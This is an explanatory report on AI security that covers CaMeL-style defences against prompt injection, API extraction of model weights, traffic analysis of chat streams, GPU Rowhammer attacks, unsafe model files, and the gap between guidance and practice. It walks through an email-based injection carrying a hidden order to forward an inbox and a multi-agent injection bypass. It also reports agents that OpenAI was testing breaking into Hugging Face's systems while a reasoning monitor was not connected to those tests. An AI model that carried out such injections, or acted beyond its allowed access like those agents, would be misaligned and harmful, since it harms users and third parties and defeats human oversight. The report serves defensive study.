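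Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* how the parts work together. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small human-written function) checks the values and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

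The following example is illustrative. An employee asks her assistant to send the budget file to Anna, at the address in Anna's latest email. An attacker has just sent an email under Anna's name. It gives a false address and also contains a hidden instruction to forward the employee's whole inbox there. The planning model writes this program:

```
mail = latest_email(sender="Anna")
address = quarantined_model("Find Anna's address", mail)
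budget = open_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

1. The planning model finishes the program before the system opens the email, so the email can't add a step.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its text as coming from an outside sender.
3. The quarantined model reads the email, and the attack deceives it completely. It has no tool for forwarding an inbox, and the program will accept only an email address from it. The hidden instruction fails here.
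4. The model returns the attacker's address. The interpreter stores it with a label showing that it came from the email.
5. The program tries to send the budget. The policy allows the file to go only to people who may already read it, or to an address that the user typed herself. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses the call.

Separating planning from reading stops the injected order to forward the inbox, but only the labels and the policy stop the budget from being sent to the false address. Without a rule about attachments, the attacker would have received it. The refusal is also useful to the security team, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts.

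The policy would also block the real Anna if she had written from a new address, because the labels record where an address came from, not whether it is genuine. Conversely, if the employee had typed her boss's address and asked for a summary of the email to be sent there, the policy would allow the call, and the attacker could influence the summary.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 57 AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack and the share of standard attacks that succeeded.

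| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks successful, no defence | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points. The few attacks that got through were all in the travel tasks, probably because one of the benchmark's travel attacks is meant only to plant a sentence in the agent's answer, and CaMeL checks tool calls but not answers.

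For Claude Haiku 4.5, the firm would give up 30 points and gain nothing against the standard attack. CaMeL's advantage would have to come from stopping attacks that nobody has tried yet. Accepting that loss is reasonable after CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, but it would be hard to justify to a product manager.

Some of the lost tasks can't be recovered, because they conflict with the design. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them. The planner can't plan for notices it isn't allowed to see, and letting the agent obey them would permit the behavior that prompt injection exploits. But such tasks are rare in the benchmark. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected that an email and calendar assistant would lose little by fixing its plan in advance, since its choice of actions should seldom depend on the emails' content. If they are right,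 most of the tasks are lost for some other reason.

Agents using CaMeL complete fewer tasks partly because weaker models write bad programs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) tested the defence with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But when they were not under attack, the agents completed 24.9% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% with no defence, and used more than three times as many tokens. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program.

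*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss in completed tasks from its extended version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved. That fits the explanation about bad programs, though the table doesn't show a simple trend: DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the most tasks without a defence and had the largest drop with CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in the original researchers' tests, well above any result in the table. A firm should therefore measure the loss with its own model and tasks.

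Xu and colleagues responded by taking the security decisions away from the model. Before reading any outside data, the model in their system, CapLite, lists all the actions that change anything. Fixed code then works out from each tool's description which details decide who or what the action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. An action goes ahead only if the user's request contains exactly those details or the user confirms them. In the budget example, CapLite would have stopped and asked the employee to confirm the address, because she hadn't typed it.

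None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. Its agents completed 29.0% of their tasks under attack, about the same as CaMeL's 27.2% but much less than the 50.2% without a defence. They used fewer tokens than the undefended agents. Many of the failures came from plans that left out a necessary action, and 8–12% came from requests for confirmation, which nobody answered in the test, though a user would answer some of them in practice. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, so the false summary to the boss would still get through.

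### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, but firms increasingly let one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without any policies. One agent took the user's request, another read a database, and the third sent messages. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

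The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put its summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the hidden instruction and added a step to email the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and outside data, so that the data stays labeled as untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

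On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the two channels. The benchmark understates the remaining gap because an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. Testing each agent separately is therefore not enough.

Tallam and Miller, of the security start-up SentinelAI, point out other limits. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website gives the attacker direct access to the planner. Data can also leak through a program's behaviour. If the program repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number, anyone who can see the requests can count them and learn the number. Each tool also needs a policy that someone has to write and maintain, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools.

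Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks its policies only when the program reaches each tool call. A program that breaks a rule at its last step will already have used time and money on all the others. Their addition, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against the rules before anything runs. If it finds a possible violation, it sends the planner an example of how the program could go wrong so that the planner can repair it. CaMeLoT can also reject some safe programs, because it considers loop repetitions that would never happen.

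Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because their next step usually depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a single program in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined model reads the screenshots, and the run stops if a second check detects an attack.

### Meta's Rule of Two

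A product team that can't rebuild its agent around an interpreter can use a simpler rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from three properties and allows an agent no more than two of them in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If the agent needs all three, it shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The team can block the attack by removing or restricting any one of the three. The assistant might read emails only from trusted senders, which removes A. It might have no access to real private data, which removes B but would make it useless for most people. Or it might send emails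 only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft, which restricts C.

For a travel assistant, Meta keeps A (processing untrusted input) and B (access to private data) and restricts C (changing things or communicating externally). The user confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This prevents it from leaking private data through a web address, without relying on a filter to recognise that data. A coding agent inside a company keeps B and C, so the team lets it read only material from known authors. An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it can search the web first and then read internal data, as long as it loses the ability to communicate externally before reading that data.

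The Rule of Two is easy to apply because a team can check it against the list of an agent's tools and data sources. It is coarser than CaMeL because it takes away a whole ability for a session, while CaMeL lets an agent keep all three abilities and checks each value it uses. Meta published the rule without test results, so there is no figure for how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it prevents an agent from completing.

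The difficult part is deciding what counts as trusted, since a friend's email account may have been hacked or the friend may forward someone else's message. Restricting recipients also leaves a gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker could have the assistant email a colleague asking them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. Such an email would stay within the company, leak nothing, and come from someone the colleague trusts.

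David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose information it processes. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do. This would stop the message to the colleague, unless the stranger could already have sent it in the user's name. It would also stop the assistant from filing an expense claim based on an emailed receipt, which the agent in the earlier example does.

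### What firms provide and what they leave to users

Meta's protections for developers are mainly filters and LlamaFirewall, a framework for combining them. The filters include Prompt Guard; Llama Guard, which classifies harmful content; and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. Meta recommends these protections in addition to the Rule of Two, and still prefers ordinary software restrictions and human approval for satisfying the rule.

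Customers have to supply much of the rest. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions it is allowed to take there. The guide makes the customer's security team responsible for verifying whom an agent is acting for and keeping its tasks within permitted bounds. Someone at the company therefore has to write a table of permissions like the one for the expenses agent.

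Willison quotes a more demanding principle that Google has adopted, which requires systems to reliably distinguish an authorised user's instructions from all other input. If David C is right, a model can't do this by itself, so the software around it has to. CaMeL meets the requirement for a single agent because only the user's request reaches the planner.

User approval is the most common fallback, but it is less effective than it seems. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, checking a draft email is a small burden at a desk but a much larger one through a voice assistant. Even careful users can't see invisible characters, and tired users approve things they shouldn't. When users don't understand a command, their answer tells the assistant little. Meta also mentions users who click through warnings without reading them, and hopes that other AI agents will eventually do some of the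 checking. Attackers could try to deceive those agents too, since they would also be language models.

Tallam and Miller suggest asking users for approval less often. An agent could read low-risk data without asking, request a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files based on outside data, and require strong approval for emails and payments. The wording of the question also matters. In the budget example, "Send budget.xlsx to Anna?" makes it easy for the employee to say yes. CaMeL's labels would let the assistant add that the address came from an email it has just read and that the employee has never typed it herself.

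## How do research findings become deployed protections, and why do many not?

CaMeL came out of research laboratories, and a firm that wants its protection has to rebuild an agent around it. Other findings have reached products within months. Usually, researchers find a weakness, tell the vendor privately, and agree not to publish until a set date, often 90 days later, so that the vendor can prepare a fix before attackers read about the problem. The vendor changes its product, the researchers publish, and occasionally a standards body adds a provision or control based on the finding.

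Whether a research finding becomes a deployed protection depends a lot on who has to act. A vendor that can make the change on its own servers protects even customers who have never heard of the problem. If the vendor can only recommend a setting or a safer file format, each customer has to make the change, and many don't.

### Part of a model for under $20

Weights can leak without anyone breaking into a server. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a matrix, W, which is part of the model's weights:

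scores = W × internal numbers

The internal list is much shorter than the list of scores. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, the internal list has 4,096 numbers, while the list of scores has 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. Once an outsider has collected more than 4,096 lists of scores from this model, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists therefore equals the length of the internal list, known as the model's width. The outsider can then calculate the matrix itself, apart from a transformation that can't be determined from outside.

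*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that parts of OpenAI's commercial models could be extracted through its API, the interface through which customers' programs send queries. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also learned the width of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. They agreed and deleted the data.

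A blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports that the team built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected services in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

The attack depended on two API features. One, "logit bias", let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and the other returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Google and OpenAI limited customers' ability to use both in the same query. Customers kept most of what they were paying for, because they could still use logit bias for legitimate purposes such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack.

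The fix makes the attack more expensive but does not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues estimate that combining the features made the attack about ten times cheaper, so extracting the $2,000 matrix might now cost something like $20,000. A serious thief could easily afford that but would still get only one layer, and the team sees no obvious way to extend the method to the others. Stronger defences would have had greater drawbacks. Random noise in the scores can make a model less useful. A cap on queries per prompt would require the provider to track queries across all its customers, because an attacker could open many accounts, and those records would create a privacy risk.

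ETSI's standard requires developers who offer an API to apply controls against attacks through it, such as rate limits. A rate limit would have slowed the extraction. But a developer could meet this requirement and still offer the two features together, so an engineer has to read the paper to learn about that combination.

APIs still reveal some internal details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues show that 20 of the probabilities returned by a single query are enough to identify the number format a model uses for its scores. The format is much less valuable than a layer of weights, but a provider may not have meant to disclose it.

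### Chat topics in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text of a chatbot's answer but hardly changes its length. Most chatbots also send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so that the user doesn't have to wait for the full text. Someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the size and timing of each packet.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the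 share of target conversations it finds.

The researchers also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch between 5% and 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is shaky because the researchers would have needed far more unrelated conversations than they collected to show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. They also warn that real traffic may differ from their test data.

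McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random-length string of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, and Mistral adds a similar field. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes the episode as a successful collaboration and an "industry-wide response" but does not mention the refusals. McDonald and Bar Or name only four of the 11 providers whose 28 models they tested as having deployed fixes, although some of the others, such as Google and Amazon, had models that already leaked less.

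In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that packet sizes could help an eavesdropper reconstruct an assistant's answers. They reported this through the bug bounty programme of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and hosts AI models. Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024, 17 months before OpenAI did.

How well padding works is disputed. On GPT-4o mini, a model hosted by Microsoft, it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, and the researchers' projections partly support this. Those projections use a score of 93.4%, measured on the same model before the fix. If one conversation in 10,000 were a target, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the targets would have been right in only 2.3% of alarms. But one trying to catch only a twentieth would have made no false alarms, and that might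 well be enough for a government looking for a few dissidents to arrest.

Microsoft also tested its padding against its own attack. *NetEcho* (2025), published a month earlier, describes a different attack, which tries to recover the whole conversation and not only its topic. In tests on medical and legal applications built on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, despite the vendors' defences. As with prompt injection, a defence that works against a known attack may do much worse against a different one.

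Other measures have greater drawbacks than padding. Sending tokens in groups of five makes text appear in bursts, and lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered it by a similar amount but doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of documentation for programmers, explains that padding is on by default, but developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. A company that does this in its own app switches it off for all its users, who can't see the setting.

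A firm that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't get the vendors' fixes. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten such models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time. It also identified which of six kinds of request, such as programming or summarising, was being made 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. They used only 60 different prompts, so the second figure might fall with more varied requests. The results still give such firms a reason to add padding themselves, but doing so takes an engineer who has heard of the problem.

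### Flipped bits on Nvidia's chips

Rowhammer, the memory-corrupting attack that Guo and Tomlinson describe, had been a problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade when *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that it also works on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, the A6000, which is popular in workstations and available from cloud providers. The attack caused only about 16 wrong bits per gigabyte, but that was enough to damage the accuracy of AI models stored there. On a shared processor, one customer could in principle damage another customer's model.

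Nvidia recommends that owners switch on error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. With ECC, the processor stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair any single wrong bit in that block and detect two, although three or more may go undetected. The extra bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte card, and the additional work slows the processor down, so an operator loses capacity and speed even if it is never attacked.

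For about a year, ECC stopped every published attack of this kind. Then, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto produced 114,488 wrong bits per gigabyte on the same model of processor, about 7,000 times as many as in the original attack. Across that processor and three related models, they found roughly 190,000 wrong bits, including 387 blocks with two wrong bits and two blocks with three. ECC would have repaired nearly all the errors, but an attacker needs only one that it can't repair.

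With ECC on, the new attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour, because the processor shuts down when it detects an error it can't repair. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. The team also showed that an attacker with an ordinary account could still take full control of the machine. Lin and colleagues conclude that attackers can easily bypass ECC. That seems a little strong as advice to operators, since ECC still stops the earlier attacks and turns many of the new ones into noticeable crashes.

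The researchers tested the attack with ECC enabled on only one of the four processors because they had rented the others from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. Those customers therefore couldn't follow Nvidia's recommendation to use it. Under the CSA's scheme of roles, enabling ECC is the cloud provider's responsibility, but doing so would reduce the memory it can rent out by 6.25%.

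Lin and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The wait of nearly four months was longer than the usual 90 days. Hardware is harder to change than an API, and Nvidia can't replace the memory in cards it has already sold.

### Model files that run code

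The agencies behind the 2023 guidelines warned that opening a model file can run an attacker's code. The cause is pickle, the standard way of saving objects in Python, the programming language most AI developers use. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object when it opens the file. One of the instructions calls a named function. Ordinary files use it to rebuild data structures, but the format doesn't restrict which function a file may name, so a malicious file can start any program that the user could start, even if the user never runs the model.

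Weights are only large tables of numbers, so a file that stores them doesn't need to contain instructions. Safetensors, a format first released in September 2022, has a short header that lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions from the file to run. The CSA recommends Safetensors in its control on safe file formats, so this finding has reached a control catalogue.

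Software makers can also reduce the danger for people who still have pickle files. Since version 2.6 (January 2025), PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has by default accepted only a limited set of approved instructions from these files. Like the padding of chat traffic, this protects developers who never think about it. They can still turn the restriction off, though, and some will if an old file fails to load.

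A publisher can sign a model so that users can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it, which a safe file format doesn't show. A signing program computes a hash of every file in the model, including its settings, and signs the list of hashes with the publisher's secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if an intruder has changed even one weight or replaced a file with an older version. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

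The measures protect against different things:

| Measure | Prevents code from running on loading | Reveals later changes | Shows who published the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Yes | No | No |
| Published hash | No | Yes, unless the attacker replaces the hash too | No |
| Signature | No | Yes | Yes, if the user knows the right key |

None of these protections detects a model that its own publisher trained to misbehave. Safetensors also covers only the weights, and some models need extra Python code from the same download page, which can be just as dangerous as a pickle file. A firm that wants to load only safe files would set its loading program to refuse both pickle files and this extra code. A tester could check the setting with a harmless pickle file, which the program should reject before opening.

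### How many published models use the safe format

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, shows the format of each file, so anyone can measure the adoption of safetensors, a free and safe format for saved models. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) covers 4,023 of its model repositories, which contained 22,834 files with saved models. Only 9,368 of the files, or 41%, were in safetensors. The other 59% were in formats that the study classifies as unsafe, two years after safetensors appeared.

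The three most common formats in the unsafe group were PyTorch's pickle-based one, NumPy and ONNX. An ONNX file describes a model's structure as data and doesn't run code on loading the way a pickle file does, so the share of files with that particular danger must be below 59%. The figure also counts files, not downloads. A publisher may offer the same model in two formats, and one popular model may matter more than a thousand unused ones. An unsafe format isn't evidence of malice, since nearly everyone who uploads a pickle file has saved a model the way an old tutorial recommends. The count is from 2024, and the share of safetensors has probably grown since.

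Converting models to Safetensors also takes some work. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), which draws on community discussions, usage patterns and automatic conversion tools, recommends that developers verify that a model performs as well after conversion as before. This is a small job for one model but a large one for a company with hundreds, and a team that skips it may blame the format for any fault it finds later.

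Signing will be harder to measure because a signature protects only the people who check it. A repository can count its signed models, but it can't track whether the people who download them check the signatures.

### What researchers assume and what operators have

Most research on attacks against AI never gets as far as these examples. A long-standing complaint is that researchers study attackers who don't exist. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) repeated it. A gradient here shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's answer, and computing one normally requires the model's weights. From three case studies of real systems, the paper concluded that actual attackers get past AI with simple tricks, and that security staff had therefore given low priority to defences against the sophisticated attacks in the research literature.

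Findings became protections more easily in the three disclosure cases partly because the researchers assumed attackers would have little access. They attacked the models as paying customers, watched network traffic from outside, or ran programs on a processor they could rent. Vendors could not plausibly argue that attackers would lack such access.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined the mismatch from the defenders' side in *SoK*, a review of 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supply and hospitals. In their account, researchers typically run repeatable experiments offline, with clear system boundaries and data they can inspect. A power grid operator has to keep the grid running, has few chances to test anything, and depends on old equipment and vendor-controlled AI components. A defence that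 works in a paper may therefore be undeployable because it needs full access to the model, large amounts of labelled data, or frequent retraining.

One obstacle to deploying defences against poisoned training data is that many of them require somebody to examine the data, and an operator that buys a model usually can't see what the vendor trained it on. Even a careful operator can then only ask the vendor for assurances, or test the finished model and hope the tests trigger anything an attacker planted.

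Researchers also tend to test a model on its own. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident reports and advisories from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these documents, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, who is short of time and used to the assistant being right, accepts it. The change strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other automated tools reuse the same false information. A test of the model alone might find nothing wrong, since the model summarised its sources correctly.

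Their count of sources supports this. They assigned 157 sources to new AI capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 to how failures spread between systems. A source could count towards several topics, and the team warns that the counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often such failures happen. But a gap this large suggests that researchers have written least about the failures that could harm a grid operator most.

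Success also means different things to the two groups. Researchers report the share of attacks that a detector recognises. Thapa and colleagues want to know how long it takes from the start of an incident until staff have contained it, including the time to understand the alarm, get a decision approved and carry it out. False alarms also matter more in operation. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests makes 10 mistakes in a test with 1,000 harmless prompts, which looks acceptable in a paper. At a company that handles 100,000 harmless requests a day, it would produce 1,000 false alarms daily, and staff would soon stop reading them.

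Even a sound finding may lack a procedure for applying it. According to the review, principles such as robustness or human oversight don't specify when operators should escalate, how to take a suspect model out of service, or how to return to the previous version without stopping the plant. Researchers get little credit for writing the procedures that would turn these principles into controls. It can also be unclear who is responsible, for instance whether the vendor or the operator approves an update.

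Thapa and colleagues reviewed published work rather than observing operators, and much of their evidence about operating conditions comes from government, industry and policy documents. They explain well why a defence may fail to transfer, but they don't measure how often each obstacle is the cause. The five criteria they propose for judging defences, which include time to containment, still need to be tested in a real plant.

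### In defence of unlikely attacks

Academics have a good reply to the charge that they study attackers who don't exist, because an attack with no apparent use can later work on commercial systems. The team that extracted the last layer of OpenAI models found its method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when it realised the method would work on commercial language model APIs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the team admits that most people, itself included, had thought such extraction impractical, and that research on attacks against AI had a poor reputation because the attacks seemed not to work outside the laboratory.

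The other two cases have a similar history. Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors for years before anyone tried it on the chips that run AI. Analysis of encrypted traffic began with attempts to work out which websites people were visiting. In both cases, older work unrelated to language models let researchers find the weakness quickly once there was something worth attacking.

These examples are all successes, though, and nobody has listed the attacks that seemed unlikely in 2020 and are still useless. The extraction was also less damaging than it sounds, since Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. A vendor with a limited budget can reasonably leave most such papers unread until someone demonstrates the attack on a real product.

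Their case for demonstrating and publishing the attack is stronger. If an attack is simple enough for one group to discover, others can discover it too. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness in the APIs at about the same time.

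## How wide is the gap between guidance and practice?

The gap between AI security guidance and practice consists of several problems, though people often speak of it as one. Some instructions are too vague to carry out, like ETSI's "proportionate protections". Others are clear, but firms still don't follow them. Sometimes a firm does follow a clear instruction and the resulting measure fails. These problems need largely different remedies. Better wording won't help a firm that never opened the document, and another reminder to build a defence won't help a firm whose defence has just failed.

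### Instructions too vague to follow

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, a February 2025 preprint, tries to measure how vague AI guidance is. It reviews three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI (ALTAI). It records a "security concern" wherever a recommendation could weaken security if a firm followed it as written, and finds 136.

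Many of these concerns resemble the problems in ETSI's standard. NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and recommends "regular tracking" without giving a frequency. The ICO suggests that firms map how data moves through their systems but doesn't require it. The researchers sorted the concerns by cause, and their counts total 60 cases of missing steps, 33 of ambiguous wording, 31 of weak data protection and 12 of unenforceable controls. Missing steps and ambiguous wording account for 93 of the 136 concerns (68%), which supports the complaint that engineers can't work from such documents.

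The headline figures are harder to defend. According to the researchers, NIST's framework leaves 69% of the identified risks "unaddressed", ALTAI 75% and the ICO toolkit 80%. This sounds as if somebody had listed the risks to AI systems and checked which ones each document covers. What the researchers did was rate each concern for probability (from 1 to 5) and severity (from 1 to 4), combine the two into a risk level, and calculate

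share "unaddressed" = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns

Every concern on the list is a fault in the document, so the formula can't separate addressed risks from unaddressed ones. It shows how serious the researchers thought the faults were. A document with a single serious fault would score 100%, and one with 50 serious faults and 50 minor ones would score 50%.

The percentages also disagree with the researchers' own counts:

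| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The researchers give yet another figure for NIST, 56%, in their discussion, and they swap the totals for NIST and ALTAI in one table. The three documents are nearly equal on the counts above, so there is no basis for calling the ICO toolkit the worst.

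Other parts of the method are sounder. The five researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, scoring at least 0.84 for every document on a scale where 0.8 is high. Four industry experts then spent about an hour each checking a selection that favoured the most serious concerns, and the researchers dropped 12 as a result. But nobody checked for problems the audit had missed. The researchers acknowledge that the three documents weren't written as security standards, and say they are criticising the firms that treat them that way. To illustrate the dangers, the researchers use cases such as a 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem, but NIST published its framework in 2023, so the breach can't show what happens to a firm that follows the framework.

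Technical terms can be vague too. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it, and many firms claim to run their AI agents in one. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder reviewed publications by OWASP, NIST, MITRE, the CSA and RAND and found almost nothing that would let a buyer score one sandbox against another. He prefers a classification from March 2026, still under community review, that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary and the handling of credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A rule that the program inside can ignore scores 1, while one that the core of the operating system enforces irrevocably scores 3. Coder has a commercial interest in the subject, but an engineer could apply this scale to a real system, which isn't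 possible with most of the documents he reviewed.

### Clear instructions that firms don't follow

Measuring this gap properly would require knowing what a firm was told to do and then inspecting its systems, but most surveys only ask its managers. In 2020, Microsoft researchers reported on interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and were looking for guidance. The study shows that these firms wanted instructions, but it came out three years before the agencies' 2023 guidelines, so it can't show whether firms follow them. The 28 organisations were also not a random sample, so the proportion lacking tools can't be generalised to industry as a whole.

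Security vendors publish many newer figures, which deserve less weight. A vendor often surveys people who are already interested in its subject, and it has something to gain from a large gap. The wording can also decide the result. If a survey asks, "Do you have security controls specific to AI?", a firm that protects its model weights with an ordinary access policy and a log may answer no, although it has done much of what ETSI wants, while a firm with a one-page AI policy that nobody reads may answer yes. Random sampling, which the UK government uses for its annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey, removes the bias toward interested respondents but not the wording problem, because the answers still depend on what respondents believe about their firms' systems.

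Practitioners' impressions have similar limits. Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, claims that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their incident response plans. His claim appears without data in the abstracts NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May. He may well be right. He has seen many incidents, but mostly at firms where something had already gone wrong, and his employer sells help with the problem.

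Inspection, such as counting the safe model files on Hugging Face, gives better evidence, but researchers rarely have access to a firm's own systems.

A few companies have now described their own systems after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents but, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), not the tests in which the break-in began.

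Clear guidance on this point already existed. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had advised organisations in 2024 to assume that a breach is inevitable or has already happened, and to be able to detect and contain it quickly. OpenAI had a suitable tool but hadn't connected it to one of its riskiest activities.

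In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a reason for switching off some other safeguards. It runs such tests without the filters that normally stop a model from hacking because it wants to measure the most the model can do. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only observes and raises an alarm, since such a monitor needn't change the agents' results.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is for the current monitor, which OpenAI improved using what it learned from the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI also found that its models can be over 100 times less inclined to attack infrastructure when they run with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.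 Even if both figures overstate how well the safeguards work, they suggest that much of the damage happened because OpenAI hadn't switched on safeguards it already had.

### Measures that failed in the 2026 incidents

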